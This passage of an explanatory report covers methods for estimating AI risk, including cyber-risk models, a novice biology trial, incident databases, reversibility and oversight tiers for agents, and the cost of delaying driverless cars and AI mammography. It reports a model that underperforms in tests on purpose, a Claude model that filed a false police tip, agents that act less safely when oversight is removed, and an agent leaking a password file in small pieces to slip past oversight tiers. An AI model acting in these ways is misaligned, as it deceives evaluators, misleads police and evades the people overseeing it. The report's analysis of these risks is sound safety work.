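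The Institute then asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. It described two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
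|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Two people who accept every figure in the table could still differ fivefold on the risk by 2050 if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

All these forecasts cover everything the world does with AI, so they cannot be used as the probability that a single system, such as the benefits agency's or even a new chatbot, will cause harm.

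### Splitting a scenario into steps

A scenario-based risk model comes closer to what such a decision needs. The modeller picks a particular way in which harm could happen and estimates its parts separately. For deliberate attacks, the usual formula is

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten criminal gangs each attack ten companies a year, which makes 100 attempts. Without AI, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £10 million. The expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × £10 million = £20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3 per cent and changes nothing else, the expected loss becomes £30 million. The marginal risk is the difference, £10 million a year.

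The chance of success can be split further, into the steps of an attack. Perhaps the gangs get into half of the networks they attack, take control of a fifth of those, and extort money from a fifth of the companies they control. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. If AI raises the chance of taking control from 20 to 30 per cent, the overall chance rises to 3 per cent. Splitting up the attack shows defenders which step AI makes easier for the gangs. In this example, a company could respond by making it harder to take control of its network.

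AI can also affect several parts of the formula at once, and the effects multiply. If it raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss is £45 million. Either change alone would add £10 million, but together they add £25 million.

The baseline matters just as much. If a freely available model already lets the gangs succeed 2.9 per cent of the time, a new model that raises the rate to 3 per cent adds only £1 million a year. It would add £10 million a year compared with a world without AI.

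### Models of AI-assisted cyber attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, covering attacks from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. One model covers *ransomware* attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. For attackers without AI, they estimated ten groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives expected damage of about $102 million a year.

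To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks), one made up of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI system could do, and to estimate each part of the formula for attackers who had that system. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

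This takes weeks or months for a single scenario, so the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human experts.

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a plausible value for each part of the formula, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a range instead of a single figure. With the simulated experts, the ransomware model gave these annual losses:

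| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that can do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper figure in the first row is about 200 times the lower one. The most likely value is close to the $102 million estimated without AI, but this does not mean that AI added nothing, because multiplying best guesses does not generally give the most likely result of a simulation. Expected harm is the average, which is well above the most likely value when a few outcomes are very bad.

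When the researchers compared the average estimates with the baseline averages, they found that the AI of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Part of this fall may be real, because unreliable tools can slow down a skilled attacker. But part of it comes from a fault in the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

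The human experts' estimates of harm from AI were much higher than the simulated experts', in some cases over ten times as high. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts alone may therefore understate the risk.

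The models also leave out defenders' use of AI, which could make them overstate the extra harm from AI. They assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers from using it, the extra harm would be much smaller. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

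*Probabilistic risk assessment*, a broader version of this approach, became prominent during the Apollo programme and later spread to the nuclear industry. Engineers there trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the chance of each. Ziosi and colleagues say that such established methods are used comparatively little on the most advanced AI.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply the method to AI systems. Assessors systematically list the hazards that could arise from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how a hazard could lead to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then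 combines the results into a report card.

As Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology paper, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts these at 90, 10 and 1 per cent, the result is 0.09 per cent, or about one in 1,100. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten, so the assessor might conclude only that the chance lies between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Such bands can separate a 4 per cent risk from a one-in-a-million risk, whereas the UK toolkit puts both in the same level.

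The method works less well for AI than for reactors. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Assessors can also estimate only the paths to harm they have thought of, which in effect gives every other path a probability of zero. Modellers normally add a "leak" term for unknown routes to success, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero in the cyber models as an explicit simplification. For some harms, the missing paths may matter so much that no figure is defensible.

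### A laboratory trial

An experiment can replace a guess about one step. Many people worry that AI will help novices do dangerous biology, and AI systems score well on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

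Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

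Other results favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69 against 55 per cent), though no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The researchers also tracked 22 stages, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the stage. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

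The same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three central tasks together, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If a risk modeller had put a novice's chance of completing such work without AI at 10 per cent, the estimate with AI would be about 13 per cent, with a range from 7 to 24. The modeller would use that range in the simulation instead of an expert's guess. The trial didn't measure how many people want to do harm, how many of them would try, or how much damage a success would cause, so the modeller would still have to estimate these.

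The modeller also can't use the same range for newer AI. In the trial, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and AI users obtained the right materials no more often than the other group did. A model that made fewer of these mistakes could help users get the right materials. People may also get better at using AI. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see how to do things by hand. Newer systems may be better at teaching that. A null result for mid-2025 models is therefore poor evidence that later ones are safe.

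In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues use benchmarks instead of trials with people, partly because a trial is expensive and covers only the models in it, while anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on a new model. But in the biology trial, models that scored well on written tests made little measurable difference in the laboratory. Benchmarks can show that a new model is more capable than the last, but occasional trials are needed to find out how much that matters in practice.

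### Anchoring and correlated errors

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. In the cyber study, experts reviewed baseline figures that the researchers had already filled in, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these figures could have influenced the experts. In a reassuring earlier check, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But the check involved only one reviewer, and the false figures may have been easier to spot than honest mistakes.

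The Delphi method carries a similar danger. From the second round on, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues could see the panel's previous answers, and their own were already filled in on the survey form. Their final agreement may partly reflect a reluctance to stand out or to change an answer, as well as good arguments.

Averaging estimates cancels errors only if some estimates are too high and others too low. One AI model simulated all five experts in the cyber study, so their estimates may have shared the same errors. This could be why they disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. Human specialists who read the same papers can also share an error, and a larger panel would not remove it.

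A model can also misstate the expected loss if it treats linked quantities as independent. Suppose the gangs make either 50 or 150 attempts a year and succeed either 1 or 3 per cent of the time, with each value equally likely. If attempts and success are unrelated, the expected loss is still £20 million. But easy attacks may attract more attackers. If the high values always occur together, the loss is either £5 million or £45 million, and the average is £25 million. Murray and colleagues say that their method leaves out this link between success and the number of attackers, so it may underestimate the risk.

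A single mistake can also affect every risk model at once. If evaluators fail to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms in tests, every estimate that uses its benchmark scores will be too low. Running more scenarios with the same scores would not reveal the problem.

### Checking a rough number

One reason to put numbers on such guesses, despite errors like these, is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If the benefits agency chooses full use over a perfect pilot to avoid more wrongful refusals, it is acting as if the chance of a fault were below 10 per cent.

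Writing down a figure also lets other people check it. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders have a reason to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

Some checks can be done with existing data. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues calculated the ransom income their figures implied for each criminal and multiplied it by their estimated number of ransomware criminals. The result was about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. That makes the baseline plausible, although two wrong figures in the model could offset each other and still give a reasonable total.

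Short-term forecasts are another way to check expert judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. Comparing these forecasts with the actual totals will show how good the experts are at this kind of prediction, but not how much of any rise AI caused, because attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at the same time.

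The catastrophe estimates are much harder to check. If dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by late 2030, the Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5 per cent could still have been right, because an event with that probability fails to happen nearly four times in five. Murray and colleagues hope to test their method sooner by publishing predictions about trials of AI-assisted hacking before the results are in.

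## Harm recorded in deployed systems and how much of it could be undone

Several public databases collect reports of harm that AI systems have already caused. They show what goes wrong in practice but are much less useful for estimating how often it happens.

Anyone can submit a news article, lawsuit or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID). An editor decides whether it describes a specific event in which AI harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The main test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. If several documents describe one event, the editor files them under a single incident. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database records public allegations and does not independently settle every factual claim.

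An incident need not involve actual harm. If a bank employee stops someone from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice, the attempt counts as near harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore includes many cases where safeguards failed but few where they worked, so nobody can use it to estimate how often safeguards work.

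MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to read the AIID's reports and rate ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test in which several models matched experts' agreed severity ratings at least as closely as two experts had matched each other, although the two experts' ratings had not matched very closely.

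The OECD runs a separate monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which also uses AI to explain why an event qualifies. In one entry, a scammer used an AI-generated image to try to get money from an elderly man. Someone stopped the scam in time, but the monitor still lists it as an incident.

The AI Incident Database held 1,449 incidents in April 2026, according to *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026). MIT's copy had 1,498 by 10 June, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* now gives a total of 1,600. Of the 1,498 incidents in the June data, 567 (38 per cent) involved malicious actors, 314 involved failures or limitations of the AI system itself, and 243 involved discrimination or toxic content.

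### Why the records give no rate of harm

Analysts can't calculate a rate of harm from incident databases alone, because the databases don't record how often people used the systems. A hundred incidents would be alarming or reassuring depending on whether they came from a thousand uses or a billion. Analysts can calculate a rate for road crashes because companies also record how far their cars drive.

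Reporting is also uneven, and MIT warns that it is voluntary and that reports vary in quality and detail. A fake video of a president is likely to make the news, but claimants can't report that software misread their medical evidence if they never learn of it. A rise in reported incidents from one year to the next could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that journalists took more interest. Figures for past years can also change because the database is continuously updated, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

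The incidents are not comparable, because one record can cover a single fake image or a fault that affected thousands of people. They also involve technologies as different as chatbots and driverless cars. Simon Mylius, a researcher on the MIT tracker, told TIME that lumping such incidents together makes it very difficult to see patterns.

Incident records also leave out the mistakes that people make without AI. If a journalist exposed the wrongful refusals at the fictional benefits agency, the AIID might record one incident for the software and none for the officials, although the officials wrongly refused more people.

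Incident databases are more useful for identifying risks than for estimating how likely they are. A well-documented incident proves that a certain kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory, and a team listing what could go wrong with a new system can search for similar incidents. But if the team finds none, it has learned little about how likely such a failure is.

### Comparing severity without units

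Severity ratings might still help an organisation decide which harms to tackle first. But injuries, lost money and lost rights have no common unit, and the severity levels only rank harms. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, AIH, that is meant to use only this ranking.

They started with 816 expert annotations of incidents from another database, AIAAIC. For each type of harm, they counted how often it affected groups such as workers, users and vulnerable people, and ranked the groups by the severity of harm to them. Each type's severity score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the harm falls on the highly ranked groups. Political and physical harms scored highest. Because severity in this version depends on which group is harmed, a bruise and a death count the same if they happen to people in the same group.

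Giudici, Sarabia and Vei avoid this problem by applying the score to MIT's ratings of individual incidents. To calculate it, they put the incidents in order of severity, plot the severity level against the share of incidents counted so far, and measure the area under the curve. The area simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − ½) / number of levels

MIT's data has six levels because some ratings are 0. If every incident were rated 1, the second-lowest level, the score would be (2 − ½) / 6 = 0.25. The score for direct environmental harm is almost exactly that, so nearly all the incidents must have been rated "negligible" for it. Malicious content had the highest score for direct harm, at 0.36.

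AIH does assume that the levels are evenly spaced, because its formula averages their ranks. Suppose 100 incidents of fraud are all rated 2, while among 100 incidents of physical harm, 75 are rated 1 and 25 are rated 5. Both types have an average rating of 2 and an AIH of about 0.42, even though only the physical harms include catastrophes.

The main method in Giudici, Sarabia and Vei's paper does not use these distances. MIT rates direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the reports separately. The researchers wanted to consider all three together, so they used a *Lorenz zonoid*, which extends the curve economists use to show how unequally people share income. For each type of harm, they counted the incidents at each severity level and measured how unevenly the counts were spread across the levels.

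This method needs no units, but it ignores the order of the levels, so a type of harm rated catastrophic in every incident would get the same result as one rated negligible in every incident. Environmental harm ranks first because almost every incident was rated negligible for it. Its index is 0.4612, and the index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating.

Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not mean a harm is more severe or more common, but suggest that it may help identify harms to examine more closely when setting priorities. An organisation that followed the ranking alone would start with the type of harm that had the lowest severity ratings.

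### Three parts of reversibility

None of these scores accounts for whether anyone could undo the harm. The AIID's standard fields don't cover reversibility either, although editors can record responses such as corrections and compensation. Investigators could often assess reversibility after an incident by checking whether anyone detected the harm, whether people could undo what the system did, and whether they could undo the consequences.

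Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents, gives the example of confidential information exposed in a public post. The owner can delete the post, but by then the information has spread.

Detection matters because nobody can correct a harm they haven't found. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, therefore multiply the share of harm that an organisation detects by the share it then remedies. Dividing the remedy into actions and consequences gives

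Share undone = share detected × share of those actions reversed × share of those people fully restored

Suppose the benefits agency finds 90 per cent of its system's wrongful refusals and reverses 90 per cent of those, and that half of the claimants who get their money back have suffered no lasting harm. The agency has reversed 81 per cent of the wrongful refusals (0.9 × 0.9) but fully undone the harm in only about 40 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5).

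In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used software to select benefit claims for checks and wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. Officials demanded that parents repay their benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Families complained for years before the government accepted that it had wronged them. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

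The authority could cancel a repayment demand and return the money, but by then some parents had lost their homes, jobs or marriages, and cancelling the debt did not restore these. Vei and colleagues also count the unequal treatment of families as a harm separate from the financial losses. The software was only one of the causes, since officials and strict rules turned suspicion into debt, and switching it off would not have cancelled any of the demands.

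A much smaller case shows that harm can go unnoticed even when it would be easy to correct. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

There was probably little to undo because the tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic could not have counted on that. If detectives had acted on the tip, a correction two months later would not have given them back the time they spent or cleared the name of anyone they had questioned.

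Late detection can turn a reversible harm into an irreversible one, as when a claimant loses their home before the benefits agency finds its mistake. An incident record would be much more informative if it gave the dates when the harm began, was noticed and was corrected, and described any damage that remained.

### Grading the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. One task can combine harmless steps with dangerous ones, so a single risk rating for the whole agent may be too strict for some steps and too lax for others. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (2026) treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in its risk and recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.

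Bahidika proposes four tiers of oversight for individual actions:

| Tier | Kind of action | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low stakes and reversible | Keep a log and audit it periodically |
| Notify | Medium stakes | Tell the user immediately, with a chance to revoke the action |
| Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves the action first |
| Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Prohibit the action, or require several people to authorise it |

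At the benefits agency, an agent could read a claimant's file automatically and request hospital records if it notified an official. It would need approval to refuse a claim, and it could never permanently delete medical evidence. Bahidika generally puts actions that outsiders can see in the "approve" tier. If Anthropic had applied that rule, a person could have stopped the false tip before it reached the police.

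Reversibility alone cannot determine the tier. Nobody can reliably take back an email, so the last row, taken literally, would forbid agents to send any. But Bahidika lets agents send non-critical emails as long as they notify the user, which makes sense because a mistake in such an email rarely matters.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that 0.8 per cent of agent actions on the company's public programming interface were irreversible. One example is sending an email to a customer, which usually does no harm. The estimate is for single actions, and an agent may take many in one task. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But irreversible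 actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would include none and others several.

Bahidika also tried the tiers on 177 AIID incidents that researchers had already classified. The classifications did not include reversibility, so the pilot used the system's autonomy and the level of harm instead. It put 121 incidents in the "automatic" tier, nine in "notify", six in "approve" and 41 in "forbid".

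All 41 incidents in the top tier had caused tangible harm. Bahidika argues that the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the 26 that involved systems with medium or high autonomy, and that the other 15 would have required only notification. But under the pilot's published rules, severe harm always leads to "forbid", regardless of autonomy, so all 41 should be classified as "forbid".

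A more serious problem is that the pilot graded each incident by its outcome, but someone overseeing an agent has to choose the tier before the action, when the outcome is unknown. The same action would have gone into the "automatic" tier if it had happened to do no harm. The pilot shows how the tiers sort past incidents, but not whether they would have prevented any.

Agents could also judge the risk of their own actions, and AURA-Eval tests how well they do this. Shang, Androna and colleagues took 157 records of agents at work and changed one feature at a time, such as how many people the action affected, how much human oversight there was or how reversible the action was. To change reversibility, for example, they could replace a delete command that keeps a recoverable copy with one that erases the file permanently. They asked 20 models what they would do next, and other AI models judged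 whether each answer was safe.

When there was no safe way to carry out the request, the leading models still chose an unsafe action in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when there was a safe way. Unsafe actions were most common in scenarios that changed oversight (60 per cent on average) or scale (57 per cent). Removing oversight made models act unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original scenario.

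In one scenario, a user asked an agent to share a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers with a marketing agency. Most of the models shown either checked with the user or found a safer alternative. When the user instead approved the sharing in advance and said they would be unavailable, all of the models shared the file, even though the data was just as private and would have been just as hard to recall.

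The test covers models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may do better. It also measures only the next decision in a written scenario. Even so, Shang and colleagues found that the models were least reliable when nobody was there to check, which is a reason not to let an agent decide which of its own actions need approval.

### Why later review cannot replace prevention

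Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, model three kinds of control over an AI agent. Review catches bad actions, recovery measures limit or reverse the damage, and prevention makes an action impossible, for instance by not giving the agent permission to delete records. In their model, enough review and recovery can reduce recoverable harm almost to zero, but only prevention reduces irreversible harm.

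Suppose a company wants its average loss in the worst 1 per cent of an agent's sessions to be no more than $2,500. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, about 0.59 per cent of sessions include an irreversible catastrophe that costs at least $50,000. These sessions would make up at least 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent, so the average loss there must be at least

0.59 × $50,000 = $29,500

Review and recovery cannot bring this below $2,500. In the simulation, many catastrophes cost much more than $50,000, and the average was about $148,000. Prevention would therefore have to remove more than 98 per cent of the irreversible harm. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any catastrophe frequent and costly enough to exceed the limit by itself.

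A company that bases its limit only on the loss that one session in 100 exceeds could miss these catastrophes, because they happen in fewer than one session in 100. The average loss across the worst 1 per cent of sessions includes them.

The result depends on review being unable to stop an irreversible action. An audit the following week cannot stop one, but an official who reads a refusal before the agency sends it can. The result is therefore no argument against requiring approval in advance, which in everyday terms is a form of prevention.

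Approval still lets some mistakes through. In a different simulation, Nagaraj and Lee let review block irreversible actions, but even at its best it misses a catastrophe in about 6.6 out of 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a service with a million sessions a year. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the safest approach to actions that are both irreversible and very harmful is to remove the agent's ability to take them.

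Removing an agent's ability to make payments prevents wrong payments, but it also stops the agent from getting emergency money to a claimant at the weekend. The model includes a price for each control, but not the benefit people lose when an agent can no longer do something useful.

### When small actions add up

Grading the risk of each action correctly can still miss harm that builds up over many actions. Bahidika calls this *tier laundering*. An agent might read a file of passwords, which counts as a low-risk action, and then send its contents to an outside website in 25 small messages. Each message might require only a notification, but together they leak the whole file, and the disclosure can't be reversed.

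The same thing can happen without any attempt to evade the rules. If an agent at the benefits agency wrongly stops one week's payment, an official can easily restore it. If it stops 12 payments in a row, the claimant may be evicted, although the twelfth decision looks no more serious than the first.

Bahidika proposes keeping running totals of an agent's actions, such as how many records it has changed and how much sensitive data it has read. When a total passes a threshold, or recent actions match a known pattern, the agent's next action moves to a higher tier. Bahidika has not tested this. Thresholds that are too low will make officials approve so many routine actions that they may stop reading them carefully, but if the thresholds are too high, the harm will be done before anyone looks.

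The totals also cover only one session at a time, so they would miss harm spread over several sessions or agents. This is a particular concern when agents share a model, because they can all make the same mistake at once. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, 256 agents needed a reserve of $153 each to cover their recoverable losses in all but the worst 1 per cent of cases if their faults were independent, and $782 each if they shared a model.

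Staff capacity also limits how much harm an organisation can undo. Suppose the benefits agency's appeals staff can reverse 200 wrongful refusals a month. They could reverse 50 in about a week, but the 10,000 caused by a hidden fault would take more than four years. Each refusal is reversible on its own, but many claimants would wait so long that getting their money back could no longer undo the harm.

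## Trials, field data and models on the cost of not deploying

Incident reports do not capture the benefits people lose when a helpful system is not deployed. To measure that loss, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the system. In a randomised trial, they can observe both. Once a system is in wide use, they observe outcomes with it and estimate outcomes without it from separate records. For a system that does not exist yet, they have to model both, so the result depends mostly on their assumptions.

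### Driverless cars

In 2017 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, so researchers could only simulate the harm from delaying them. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of RAND, a US research organisation, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how fast they improved.

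Over 30 years, releasing autonomous vehicles early would save more lives than releasing them later under every combination of conditions considered, and over 15 years it would do so under nearly all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the saving at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

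Autonomous cars that are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save relatively few lives unless they kept improving. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 deaths on US roads in 2015. If such cars did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year, while cars that were 90 per cent safer would prevent about 3,200. The large estimates of lives saved by early release depend on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road, so releasing them earlier makes them much safer sooner. The advantage of early release would shrink if engineers could learn as much from test driving, or if early crashes turned the public against the cars.

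Data from real driving has since replaced some of these guesses. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. This expansion is closer to a growing pilot than to either of the policies RAND simulated.

The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with a human benchmark built from police-reported crashes and the miles people drive. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports that in the company's own update at 170 million miles, injury crashes were down 92 per cent for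 pedestrians, 85 per cent for cyclists and 81 per cent for motorcyclists. The results barely changed as the mileage tripled, so early luck is an unlikely explanation.

Most of the remaining dispute is about the human benchmark. People often settle minor crashes without calling the police, whereas Waymo has to report its crashes to the US road safety regulator. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, especially in minor crashes. Other differences favour Waymo, because the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving an old car with poor brakes. A sober professional in a new car would be harder to beat, and would be the right comparison if Waymo's cars mostly replace ordinary taxis.

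The estimated safety benefit also depends on which city's human drivers are used for comparison. On its data page in late 2025, Waymo put the human rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Its own cars had a rate of 0.02 in San Francisco, which is about 95 per cent lower than the human rate there and 80 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix. A badly chosen benchmark can therefore change the estimate considerably, but only a much worse one would erase the advantage.

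A rate per mile also doesn't account for the extra miles a taxi drives empty to reach its next passenger. Someone driving their own car has few such miles. If one taxi mile in three is empty, the taxi drives 1.5 miles for every mile it carries someone, and an 85 per cent reduction per mile becomes about 78 per cent per passenger mile.

The data are much weaker evidence about deaths, which were the subject of RAND's simulation. US roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so average driving would have led to roughly two over Waymo's 170 million miles. Even a fleet no safer than average would have no deaths over that distance about one time in seven.

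The harm from delay is easier to estimate for serious injuries. Across all its cities, Waymo reported 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. If Waymo's cars replace similar human driving, every 100 million miles of delay means about 20 more of these crashes. Extending that figure to the whole country would assume that the cars do equally well in snow, on country roads and when other companies operate them.

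### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has better evidence because researchers can assign patients at random. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

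*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women).

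The researchers designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, meaning that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a margin they had set in advance, and AI support met that test. AusDoc's headline goes further than the result supports, because a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the two counts puts the plausible effect of AI support between about 35 per cent fewer interval cancers and 18 per cent more. For a health service that screens a million women a year, delaying AI support by a year might lead to about 210 extra interval cancers, with a plausible range from about 600 extra to 300 fewer.

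Screening with AI also detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 29 per cent increase in detected cancers. Together, these rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it.

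Screening with AI found roughly 80 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, the ones that turn up between screening rounds. Doctors would probably have found many of the others at a later screening. Some might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would have exposed women to unnecessary treatment. An estimate of the harm from waiting would be much too high if it counted all 80 as lives at risk. Interval cancers of the more aggressive types also fell by 27 per cent, which is encouraging but rests on even fewer women. The trial did not show whether AI prevents deaths.

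The clearest benefit was that radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. A hospital with a backlog could use the time saved to see other patients sooner. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Gommers and colleagues think the results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where staff are short.

Sweden's double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan, was a demanding comparison. Where only one radiologist reads each scan, AI might find more of the cancers that people miss, but it would save less reading. Good evidence can also take a long time to gather. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the final results came out in January 2026, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A health service could have adopted AI in 2023, when researchers published the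 workload results, but it would not have known whether the time saved led to missed cancers.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

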